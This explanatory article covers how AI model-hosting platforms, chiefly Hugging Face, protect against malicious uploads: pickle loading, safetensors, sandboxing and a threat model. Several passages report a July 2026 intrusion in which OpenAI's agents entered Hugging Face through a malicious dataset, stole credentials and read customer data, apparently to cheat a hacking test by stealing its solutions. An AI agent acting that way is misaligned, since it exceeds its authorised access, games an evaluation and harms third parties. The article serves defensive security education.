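# How AI model-hosting platforms protect themselves from the models and code they host

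## What model-hosting platforms store and what they run

A trained machine-learning model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training produced, and smaller ones describe how to arrange and use those numbers. A model-hosting platform is a service where people upload these files, along with datasets and small applications, so that others can find and reuse them. Most platforms also run models and applications on machines they own or rent, so visitors can try a model in a web browser without installing anything.

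Storing files and running them carry different risks. If a platform only stores files, a harmful upload does its damage on the downloader's computer. If the platform also opens the file to preview or run it, the damage can reach the platform's own machines and the other customers who share them. The risk at every stage therefore depends on whose computer processes the upload and whether anything the uploader wrote can change what that computer does.

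The main example here is Hugging Face's platform, the Hub, which is the best-known public collection of models. As of December 2026, Hugging Face says the Hub has over 3 million public models, 1 million public datasets and 2 million public applications. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models, over 500,000 public datasets and 13 million users. The number of datasets has roughly doubled in about a year, and about 2,700 new public models have been added each day. That is too many to review by hand, so the platform's checks have to be largely automatic.

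Other platforms combine storing and running in different ways. ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba started, stores models and runs them. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, stores datasets and models and runs its users' notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. Replicate mainly runs models, on its own infrastructure, and charges for the predictions. Modal runs code its customers supply and has no comparable public library. The Ollama library mainly stores models for people to download and run on their own computers.

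### From the commit to the preview

Suppose a researcher has trained a model to sort customer complaints and wants to publish the model, its dataset and a web page where visitors can try it. The Hugging Face Hub keeps each of these in a repository, a folder that records every version of its files using the version-control system Git. The Hub also offers storage without a version history and a registry for packaged applications. An upload to a repository is a commit, a recorded set of changes. The researcher's computer prepares the commit and sends it to Hugging Face, which stores it.

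The researcher's software normally shows that the commit comes from an authorised account by presenting an access token, a secret string that lets its holder act as a user or service. Anyone who copies a token with write permission can publish under the researcher's name. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, automated build systems have been able to publish models without storing such a token.

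A platform can store a commit without running anything in it, but some of the text can affect what the platform does later. On Hugging Face, a repository's README file can open with a block of settings in YAML, a plain-text configuration format. Hugging Face's servers read that block to decide which data files to display or what kind of application to build.

Each commit also triggers a malware scan of every file. The platform marks each file as "ok" or "infected" and warns visitors if at least one is unsafe, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Scanning can take a few minutes. A file with neither mark may still be waiting, or its scan may have failed. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, does part of the scanning, and Cisco has announced that it will provide the scanning platform and check every public file with an updated ClamAV engine. Hugging Face added a separate check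 for files in pickle, Python's built-in storage format, which can contain instructions that run on loading. This check extracts the list of outside code a file refers to and displays it beside the file.

The scan does not use the researcher's computer. Both checks inspect the file without loading it as a model, so the uploader's code should not run, but the uploader controls every byte the scanner reads. When the security company Wiz tested the platform in 2024, Hugging Face still let users run pickle models that its scanner had marked as dangerous, because much of the community depended on the format.

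The dataset goes through a good deal more processing. Its page on the Hub shows the contents as a table, 100 rows at a time, and the software that produces this table is the dataset viewer. To make the table appear at once, Hugging Face does the slow work in advance, in the arrangement that Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* sets out. A queue holds the jobs to be done. Programs on the company's servers, known as workers, take jobs from the queue and carry them out:

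- One kind of job lists the subsets of the dataset and its splits, such as the part for training and the part for testing.
- Another fetches the first 100 rows of each split.
- A third downloads the data, converts it to Parquet, a compact format for tables, and publishes the converted files on the Hub.

The workers store their results in a database, and the web page reads them from there. Only searches and requests for particular rows run on demand. For datasets in other formats, the automatic conversion covers only the first 5 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*. Private datasets get the viewer only if their owner pays for a plan.

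Hugging Face's own machines open a stranger's data soon after it arrives, before any visitor has asked to see it. The uploader can influence this processing through the README settings, which name the files in each split or give a pattern that matches several. Uploaders once had much more direct control, because they could supply a Python script that loaded the data, and the viewer had to run it to show the table. In October 2023 Hugging Face's staff turned the viewer off for such datasets because "some people were abusing it", as one of them wrote in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. They offered to exempt popular datasets, those with more than 100 likes or downloads. Even after that change, the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents began, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), with a malicious dataset whose loader and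 configuration ran code on a worker.

Even a dataset that contains no code can affect what a worker does. HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays, allows a file to refer to data stored outside it, which the library fetches when it reads the file. The library "has no privileges of its own", according to *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, a post on the HDF Group's forum. It runs with the permissions of the service that uses it, so a stranger's file can make the service read data that the stranger could not read directly. Platforms can guard against this by limiting which files a worker can read or by refusing to follow outside references.

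### Where a prediction runs

Once the model is on the Hub, a visitor may want to type in a complaint and see how the model classifies it. Using a trained model this way is called inference. Hugging Face built and operates its own service for this, HF Inference, formerly called the Inference API. The service's scope has narrowed, and as of July 2025, Hugging Face's *HF Inference* lists mostly tasks that ordinary processors can handle, such as classifying text or running small, historically important models like GPT-2.

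Many other predictions run on partner companies' machines. A visitor's program can reach hundreds of models through a single Hugging Face interface with a single access token, according to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*. The first four partners were Sambanova, Replicate, Together AI and Fal, according to heise online's *Hugging Face offers serverless inferences by third parties, at no extra cost*. Hugging Face passes the request along, and the partner runs the model and has to contain whatever it does.

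A company that wants the complaint model in its own product would more likely use Inference Endpoints, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment. The customer chooses a model from the Hub and an inference engine, the program that loads the model and answers requests. Hugging Face then launches a container holding the engine, the model's files and the customer's settings, and starts, stops and monitors it from then on, according to its *About Inference Endpoints*. Hugging Face says HF Inference runs on the same system.

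A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others but shares its machine's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls memory, disks and network connections for every program. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program escape its container and reach the rest of the machine. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post on the Linux and container teaching site iximiuz Labs, summarizes this bluntly: "Containers don't contain." A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program inside it has to get through a further barrier to reach the physical machine or anything else running on it. A virtual machine usually needs some extra memory and starts more slowly than a container.

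Large services often use Kubernetes to distribute containers over many machines. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines managed together, and each machine is called a node. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, and it holds one container or a few that belong together. When Wiz requested a prediction from a model it had uploaded, the model ran in a pod on a cluster in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

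These cloud machines also have a metadata service, an internal address where programs on the machine can get information about it, including temporary credentials. The node's management software needs those credentials. Wiz could also reach the address from inside its pod, although a stranger's model doesn't need the credentials.

Hugging Face rents the machines for Inference Endpoints from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Hugging Face's *FAQs* states that customers cannot log in to them. A single prediction can therefore involve a model from a stranger, settings from a paying customer, management software from Hugging Face and hardware from a cloud provider. The customer decides who may send requests. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* describes three types of Endpoint: public ones, which anyone on the internet can call; protected ones, which require a valid Hugging Face token; and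 private ones, which accept only a private connection inside the cloud provider's network.

The person who uploaded the model can influence all this without access to the customer's account. A configuration file uploaded with the model sets how the platform runs it, and in some formats the model file can itself contain code. Wiz uploaded a pickle model containing its own code, and Hugging Face's infrastructure executed that code when it loaded the model. The researchers concluded that "AI models in practice are actually code", which is literally true of pickle models. It is less true of formats that store only numbers and their layout, where the remaining risk comes from the program that reads the file and any code supplied with the model.

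### Spaces and Jobs

The last piece of the researcher's upload is the web page for visitors, an application that Hugging Face calls a Space. Its code is stored in a Git repository like everything else. The creator chooses one of three types, which determines whose machine runs the code. A static Space consists of web pages and scripts that run in the visitor's browser, so Hugging Face only has to deliver the files. A Gradio Space is a Python program that uses Hugging Face's own library for demonstration pages. For a Docker Space, the uploader writes a Dockerfile, a list of steps for building a container and starting a program in it. Both Gradio and Docker Spaces run the uploader's code on the platform's machines by design, and Hugging Face advertises in *Spaces* that users can "host an arbitrary Dockerfile".

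Every new commit makes the Space rebuild and restart. The uploader's code can execute during both the build and the run, which may take place in different environments. Wiz found the environment of a running Space "quite restrictive and isolated", but during the build, Wiz's code could reach an internal store of container images that other customers' Spaces also used. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on mitigations afterwards, so the finding describes the platform as it was in 2024, but build machines pose the same kind of risk for any service that builds software for strangers.

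By default, a Space gets two processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 50 gigabytes of temporary disk, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. Owners can rent more powerful hardware, up to eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors at $20 an hour. The platform blocks outgoing requests except on ports 80, 443 and 8080, the numbered channels that web traffic normally uses, but this rule does not restrict which sites a Space can contact. Hugging Face's *Docker Spaces* specifies that the container in a Docker Space runs under user ID 1000, an ordinary account without administrator rights.

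Many Spaces need credentials, for instance to call a paid service. Owners can store these as secrets, and the settings page does not show a secret's value again after it is saved. The application can still read the value, and so can the build steps of a Docker Space if the Dockerfile specifies this. When another user duplicates a public Space, the copy includes its ordinary variables but not its secrets. A "protected" Space keeps its source code private while the application stays open to the public, so visitors cannot check what the code does with confidential information they enter.

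Creating a Gradio or Docker Space now requires a paid plan, with one exception. Free personal accounts in good standing can have up to two Gradio Spaces on ZeroGPU, which assigns graphics processors to applications only while they need them. The charge probably makes throwaway accounts less attractive to attackers, though it involves no check of the code.

Jobs, the remaining service, runs programs without a web page. The user supplies a command, a container image and a choice of hardware, and Hugging Face runs the command on its infrastructure. Users can, for example, train a model or process a large dataset. Any user or organisation with a positive credit balance may start a Job, according to Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*. A malware scan can do little here because the service is meant to run whatever program the customer supplies. The platform's safety depends on how well it confines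 that program.

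## Who could attack such a platform, and through what

Hugging Face's Spaces and Jobs are designed to run users' code, so unfamiliar code on the company's machines is not a sign of an attack. Security engineers distinguish attacks from normal use by writing a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, who might attack it and whom an attack would harm.

### Assets, attackers and victims

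A model-hosting platform has four main assets:

- Private models and datasets, which customers expect nobody else to read.
- Credentials, such as access tokens and the secrets that Spaces use, which can open further systems.
- The integrity of public files, since a change to a popular model reaches everyone who downloads it afterwards.
- Computing power, which an attacker can use at someone else's expense. Hugging Face's content policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, bans cryptomining.

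An attack can reach some of a platform's assets and miss others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained several of Hugging Face's service credentials. They also read five customer datasets, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or Space.

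Criminals have used the Hub to attack the computers of people who trust it. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer describes a repository it found that May, which imitated an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter. The repository's description nearly copied OpenAI's but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, that script installed a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Most of that popularity was probably fake, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed two machine-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown.

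There is less evidence of attacks by states. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware called LAMEHUG in deceptive emails to government officials. It attributed the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored group (The Hacker News, 2025). LAMEHUG sent requests to language models on Hugging Face as any customer might, so the attackers did not need to break into the platform.

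Some suspicious uploads come from curious users and security researchers. The article *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model named goober2 that tried to open a remote connection from the computer that loaded it. Like many other flagged models, it appeared to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers made it. Counts of flagged models therefore overstate the number of criminals, but a researcher's test file can be just as dangerous to someone who loads it by mistake.

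Autonomous agents are the newest kind of attacker, and their goals can be unusual, so a platform that holds little a thief could sell may still be a target. Hugging Face believes that the agent in the July intrusion was trying to cheat on a test of its hacking ability by stealing the solutions. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days.

Any of these attackers can open an account or take over someone else's. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a developer who uploads harmful code from an attacker who hijacks a respected account and changes a model people already use. An attacker can also tamper with a copy of a model on its way to the user, or in the user's local cache, while the original on the hub stays clean. Careless authors add to the danger too, for instance by leaving passwords in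 their code.

The victims fall into four groups: downloaders, other tenants, the platform itself, and third parties who may never have heard of it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. A flag means that a scanner found something dangerous, which the author may have put there innocently. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, and flagged models also appeared in over 1,200 Spaces. One sentiment-analysis model had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) describes an attack on third parties, in which attackers stored malicious phone software on the platform and spread it through fake security apps.

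### Five kinds of case

A hosted artifact or workload causes an intrusion when it gives someone access to data, or control over a computer, without the owner's permission. This can happen in five ways, and each requires a different control.

**A file runs code when someone loads it.** Pickle files can do this, and so can Python files stored beside a model, because some loaders import them if the user agrees to trust the repository's code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can't access the victim's computer or influence its settings. The attacker only has to craft a file and get someone to load it. The controls are file formats that can't contain executable instructions and loaders that run in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to anything else.

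**Application code escapes its limits.** The platform has agreed to run the code in a Space or a Job, so an intrusion begins only when that code crosses the isolation boundary, the mechanism meant to keep a workload from reaching other tenants or the platform's own systems. Wiz crossed this boundary in its 2024 tests. Stronger isolation is the main control, because even a perfect scanner could not determine what a useful program might do once it found a gap.

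**Data or configuration misleads a processing program.** An upload that contains no program can still make the software that reads it do something its operator did not intend. The HDF5 files in the July intrusion are an example. Heber (2026), the executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, notes that the files were valid and that the HDF5 library executed none of the attacker's code. The library only followed the files' references to outside data, as its documentation says it should. Platforms can protect themselves by refusing such references and limiting what the reading program can open.

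**A program acts on a hosted model's outputs.** According to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), the LAMEHUG malware prompts models on Hugging Face to write commands for spying and stealing data, then uses those commands on the victim's computer. Wiz describes a more ordinary danger, in which an application puts a model's prediction into a database query without checking it. Even a correct prediction can then damage the database. The application should check outputs before using them and have only the permissions its task requires.

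**An outside attacker uses an upload to get in.** The upload provides the first foothold by running code or misleading a program. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, then used stolen credentials to move further. Hugging Face was not hosting these agents, and no hosted model broke out of its container. Safer dataset processing would have blocked this route, and tighter limits on credentials and internal connections would have reduced what the agents could reach once inside.

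### Why weights do nothing on their own

To run a model, a program turns the input into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a fixed series of calculations. A typical step computes *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the input to that step, *W* and *b* are weights, and *f* is a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The complaint-sorting model outputs one score for each category. A language model outputs a score for every possible next fragment of text, and the program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

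This arithmetic cannot open a file or contact a website. Safetensors files come close to this ideal because they hold only weights and one block of descriptive metadata, as Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains.

Many files that people call models contain more than weights. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can save a model as a graph, which is a list of operations to carry out, and some operations write files. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine such operations into a harmful program. TensorFlow's developers warn that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. They also describe how stored values alone can do harm. If a program builds a file path from a value stored with the weights, an attacker who changes that value can change which file the program reads or writes.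 Digregorio and colleagues add that a weights-only file just shifts the question of trust to the code that defines the model, which the user still has to get from somewhere.

An AI agent consists of a language model and a second program that acts on the model's output. The model produces text requesting an action, such as deleting a file, and the program carries it out. Containing the agent means limiting which files that program can open, which addresses it can contact and which credentials it holds. Where the model runs matters much less. For example, the LAMEHUG malware ran commands on victims' computers that were generated by models on remote servers, so confining the models more strictly would not have protected those computers. If the second program runs in a Space, the platform can confine it like any other application.

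### Hard cases

Suppose someone trains the complaint-sorting model to mark any complaint containing a certain phrase as resolved. The file holds only numbers and loads normally, so a scanner for malicious code would find nothing. The model is untrustworthy, but it gives nobody access to anything, so it is not an intrusion by the definition above. The security database that Nguyen and colleagues used similarly lists hidden behaviours separately from code that runs on loading. The model's behaviour would count as an intrusion if a company let software issue refunds based on its labels, because anyone who knew the phrase could then steer that software. The company would need to limit what the software may do without a person's approval.

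A file without instructions can also exploit a bug in the program that loads it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loading mode intended for weights. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* reports that a crafted file can corrupt the computer's memory in this mode and may lead to code execution. Such a file is an example of data that misleads the program processing it. An accidentally damaged file might crash the same loader without any attacker being involved. In both cases, the platform should update the loader and run it where a failure can do little damage.

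The hardest case to judge is a Space that stays inside its container and relays traffic for someone else. Unit 42 found one used by Blitz, a family of Windows malware that spread through tampered cheats for a mobile game. The operator ran an ordinary web application in the Space. Infected computers fetched files and commands from the application, which passed their messages to a server elsewhere. In late April 2025, Blitz had 289 registered infections in 26 countries. Nothing in Unit 42's account suggests that the application reached other tenants or Hugging Face's internal systems, so this was abuse of the platform rather than an intrusion into it. Hugging Face locked the account and blocked the malware file from returning.

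Technical limits help little here, because many legitimate Spaces also send requests to outside services. Hugging Face's content policy bans proxies and similar tools for getting around restrictions, so moderators have to judge what a relay is for. In April 2026 they paused a Space from the company InstaDeep that works out the sequences of protein fragments, and gave the reason as "trojan proxy". In the forum thread *Space flagged as "abusive, reason trojan proxy" need help unblocking*, a user who was trying to restart the Space wrote that it had worked before and that there were no errors in its logs. It is unclear from the thread whether the moderators were right.

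### Should a hub treat every upload as hostile code?

The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Anyone can upload, and an attacker may control an account that people trust.
2. Some uploads can make the computer that opens them run code or reveal data.
3. The platform cannot reliably identify those uploads in advance.
4. A mistake can harm many customers, while precautions mainly cost money and speed.

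If all four hold, the platform should treat every uploader as hostile and open each upload in a sandbox with no valuable credentials and little network access.

The July intrusion and Wiz's tests show that uploads can do this kind of damage. The claim about detection is more open to dispute, because scanners are improving. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a way to detect malicious models from their behaviour as they run, and reports four real malware samples that were passed on to Hugging Face. But finding some malicious files does not show that the rest are safe. TensorFlow's developers write that there are "no good ways" to detect malicious models and recommend running them in a sandbox instead.

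A platform could reasonably vary its precautions by file format, since running a separate virtual machine for every small text file would be wasteful. TensorFlow's developers do something similar for input data, treating a few simple formats, including PNG images and CSV tables, as safe to accept from strangers and advising a sandbox for all others. They base the list on the security record of the software that reads each format, which seems a better test than whether the format can contain code.

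The main objection is that hubs are meant to be open. New kinds of model often need their own Python code, and Siddiq and colleagues note that without it every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. In a post that accompanied Wiz's findings, Hugging Face considered banning pickle files or doing nothing about them, but chose a middle ground "for now", arguing that many uses were low-risk and that people should be able to use the tools they choose. Besides scanning files and warning visitors, it promoted safetensors and more strictly isolated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems.

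A hub can have separate rules for storing files and for running them. For example, it can let a researcher publish a pickle file but refuse to load that file outside a sandbox. The platform can therefore have its machines treat an upload as hostile code without accusing the researcher who published it.

A platform's defences protect the platform and its tenants much better than they protect downloaders, who load files on computers the hub does not control. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in code that used the flagged models, and found none that showed developers checking where a model came from or making it safe before loading it. The hub can still help downloaders by warning them clearly, making safer formats the default and removing known malicious files.

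## File formats and loaders that run code

Whether a downloaded model can run code depends on its file format and on the loader, the program that reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory (deserialization). *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based formats, which hold only content that fits a fixed layout, from code-based formats, which can also hold instructions for building objects. Pickle is code-based, and *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use it.

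### How a pickle file calls a function

A Python program holds a trained model as an object, which combines numbers and settings with the functions that use them. Python's pickle module can save almost any such object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, the module carries out the instructions in order, adding values to the top of a stack or removing them. A STOP instruction ends the process, and the value on top of the stack becomes the loaded object.

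Most pickle instructions do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an item to a list. A few can import a function by name, and others can call it. Legitimate models rely on both. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The library's author specifies a function that reads the weights, and pickle records the names of that function and the weights file. The loader later calls the function to load the weights. The pickle format doesn't limit which function a file may name.

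Python's `print` function, which displays text on the screen, makes a harmless example. A pickle file that prints "Hello" when someone loads it needs five steps:

1. Import `print` and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "Hello" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text in a tuple, a fixed list of values, because pickle passes values to a function in that form.
4. Take the function and the tuple off the stack, call the function with the text, and put the result on the stack.
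5. Stop and return the top item.

The greeting appears at step 4, before the program has received any object it could check. Since `print` returns an empty value, this file delivers no model. But its author could add the instructions for a real model after the call, and that model would load and work as usual. If the file named a function that deletes data instead of `print`, the user might see a working model and no sign of the damage.

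Many pickle files are stored under other names or inside other files. PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP archive, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The archive keeps the model's numbers in separate files and includes a small pickle file with instructions for putting them together. Nearly all of the archive is plain data, but the loader has to process the pickle file to use it.

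Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* cites a more recent case, in which an intern at ByteDance attacked training on a large group of machines. The intern hid code in checkpoints, the snapshots of a model saved during training. A rule to load only files from trusted colleagues might not have stopped the attack.

### Code that arrives beside the weights

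Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers write a step of a model as their own Python function, called a Lambda layer. An attacker can use this layer to run code, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns. TensorFlow's saved graphs and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, both permit operations that an attacker could misuse in some settings, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through either format.

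Models with new designs often come with their own Python files. Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms, including Hugging Face and ModelScope. One of their examples is DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model's repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration. Users can load the model with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. If they set the `trust_remote_code` option to true, Transformers downloads the file and runs it with the same permissions as any other program they run. PyTorch Hub, another of the five platforms, has a similar option, `trust_repo`.

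A user who sets the option accepts whatever the repository contains when it is loaded, including code a hijacker has added since the last review. Loading a fixed version that someone has reviewed avoids these later changes.

A configuration file can also name code stored elsewhere. OSV, an open database of software flaws, describes one case in *PYSEC-2026-2289*. In versions of Transformers before 5.3.0, a field in a model's configuration could name another repository on the Hub, and the library would download and run Python code from it without the user's consent. Storing the weights in a safer format would not have stopped the attack, because it went through the configuration. Loaders can prevent this kind of flaw by ignoring any field that only the library should set. Dataset loaders have had similar flaws, including one that the agents used in the July 2026 intrusion.

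### What PyTorch and Transformers refuse by default

Before version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function used ordinary pickle by default. It now defaults to the restricted mode, which lets a file use only the functions and classes on an allowlist. The allowlist covers what a loader needs to rebuild plain tensors (the grids of numbers that make up a model's weights) and some other simple types. The restricted loader would stop at step 1 of the greeting example because `print` is not on the list.

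The resulting error message gives the user two options, to switch the restriction off or to add the rejected function to the allowlist. PyTorch advises doing either only if the user trusts the file's source. Its documentation recommends switching the restriction off for old files that store a whole model object instead of a table of weights. An administrator can also force the restricted mode on for every call to the loading function in a program, which is useful for a service that opens strangers' files.

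Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had weights only in pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the restricted loader would reject. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries switch the restriction off for their users. The text-analysis library flair, for example, does this because its models need functions outside PyTorch's list. Nguyen and colleagues also found that developers who use flagged models often bypass the security settings or rely on permissive defaults.

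According to PyTorch's documentation, restricted mode does not protect against files designed to crash or overload a program, and may still allow memory corruption. This safe default also only helps people who install updates. In versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run commands despite the restriction, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). The memory-corruption flaw that GitLab reported lasted until version 2.10.0, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian Linux as vulnerable.

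Transformers has two relevant defaults. It loads a model's safetensors weights if they are available, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, and it should run a repository's Python code only if the user agrees. Researchers found several ways around that second check in 2026:

- In Transformers 5.2.0, the configuration of a model using LightGlue, a method for matching points between two images, could override the user's refusal, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026).
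- Zafran Security found three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let repositories run code without the user's agreement. People download Diffusers about seven million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.
- Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved a Python file from the repository to the user's disk before asking for consent, as CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, explains.

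The last of these was much less serious than the others. In a reply that CERT/CC published, Hugging Face noted that the library still ran the file only if the user agreed. None of Hugging Face's hosted services used the faulty part of the library, and version 5.17.0 fixed it in September 2026.

These libraries can load models in many ways, and each way needs its own consent check. Programmers can easily forget a check when they add support for a new kind of model. A sandbox limits the damage whichever check is missing, so it protects a platform better than the consent setting alone.

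### How safetensors leaves no room for instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file has three parts, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*:

- The first 8 bytes give the length of the header.
- The header is a piece of text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. It lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
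- The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

Suppose the complaint-sorting model has a small tensor, *W*, with 3 rows and 4 columns. It stores each number in the 16-bit type F16, which takes 2 bytes. The tensor's data takes up

3 × 4 × 2 = 24 bytes,

so it begins at position 0 and ends at position 24, counted from the end of the header. The header would read:

`{"W":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[3,4],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

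This text is 57 bytes long. The whole file takes 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes, unless the program that writes it pads the header with spaces.

The loader can check all of this with simple arithmetic. Each tensor's end position minus its start position must equal the number of values times the size of each value. Each tensor must begin where the previous one ended, and nothing may follow the last one. The header cannot exceed 100 megabytes, which keeps an attacker from overloading the loader with too much text. The header can also contain free-form notes, but the loader treats them as text. It never looks up a function by name or calls one specified in the file.

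Safetensors also loads quickly, because a program can read just the tensors it needs. It cut the loading time of BLOOM, a large language model, on eight graphics processors from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. This speed gave people a reason to switch even if they did not care about security.

### What the auditors found

In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the safetensors library. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had hired them in cooperation with Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity: three medium, three low, three informational, and one whose severity the auditors could not determine.

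One medium-severity finding was that the library did not check the tensors' positions against the file's actual size. An attacker could append data to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might read it as a harmless safetensors model while another read it as a Keras model with a hidden flaw. To illustrate this, the auditors made their report a polyglot that opens as a PDF and also unzips into four example files.

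Another medium-severity finding was that the size calculation could overflow. If a file declared an extremely large shape, the multiplication could produce a result too large for the computer's number type, which would wrap around to a smaller value. That wrong value might match the positions in the header, and the program would then crash when it tried to use the tensor. The last medium-severity finding was that the library had too few tests with malicious files.

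The finding of unknown severity was in a script that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded the original file with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could run code during conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step to the script. The company's online conversion service later had a security flaw too.

Trail of Bits checked the fixes in April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had also fixed the tenth, which concerned zero-size tensors, but reversed the change because PyTorch produces such tensors in legitimate models.

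The audit's most important result is that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code. This result applies to one version of one library, which two people examined for a week. They rated the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic and data handling as weak. The organisations that ordered the audit announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That title is more confident than the audit itself, though the announcement adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

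Safetensors has since become the Hub's default format for distributing models. In April 2026 it moved to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also oversees PyTorch, and the developers are working to make it available in PyTorch itself, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

### What a safe format does not prevent

The program that reads a safetensors file can still have bugs. Loaders written by other developers may not make the same checks as Hugging Face's. The format's rules forbid the JSON header from listing the same name twice, but if a name is repeated, some JSON readers keep the first entry and others keep the last. Dahlgren and colleagues warned that two loaders could therefore read different models from one file. They recommended replacing JSON in a later version of the format, but the header still uses it.

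A repository with safe weights can also contain unsafe files. When authors convert a model to safetensors, they often keep the old pickle copy for users of older software. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Repository code and configuration files carry the same risks whatever format the weights are in. A platform or company that wants the full benefit of safetensors therefore has to make its loader refuse the alternatives, rather than just prefer safetensors when it is available.

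Finally, the safetensors format does not restrict what a model has learned. The safetensors library does not check the values of the weights, and even accepts infinity and "not a number", a special value for undefined results. A valid safetensors file could therefore contain the complaint-sorting model with a hidden trigger phrase, and finding that behaviour would require testing the model.

### PickleBall's separate rules for each library

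Millions of users still need older pickle models, but PyTorch's allowlist omits functions that some of these models need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which creates a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. They reasoned that a library's source code shows which functions a legitimate model needs. A function that isn't needed to build the model probably serves another purpose.

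In the first of its two stages, PickleBall analyses the library's source code, beginning with the class that defines the model. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall lets the loader import and call that function, then examines the types of data the function needs. Otherwise, it lets the loader import the class and examines the class's variants and the types of its parts. The analysis continues until no new classes remain. The resulting policy lists what a file may import and what it may call. Across the 16 libraries in the test, the policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but at most 64 calls.

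In the second stage, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the policy while a model loads. If a file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an inactive stand-in and raises an error only if a program tries to use it. This way, a model can still load when it contains harmless data it no longer needs. For example, 12 flair models contained training records that the policy did not cover, but they loaded correctly because predictions did not require those records.

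The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, including two they had built to get past scanners. A harmless model counted as a success if it loaded and gave the same prediction as it did with ordinary pickle. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 malicious ones. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%).

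| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
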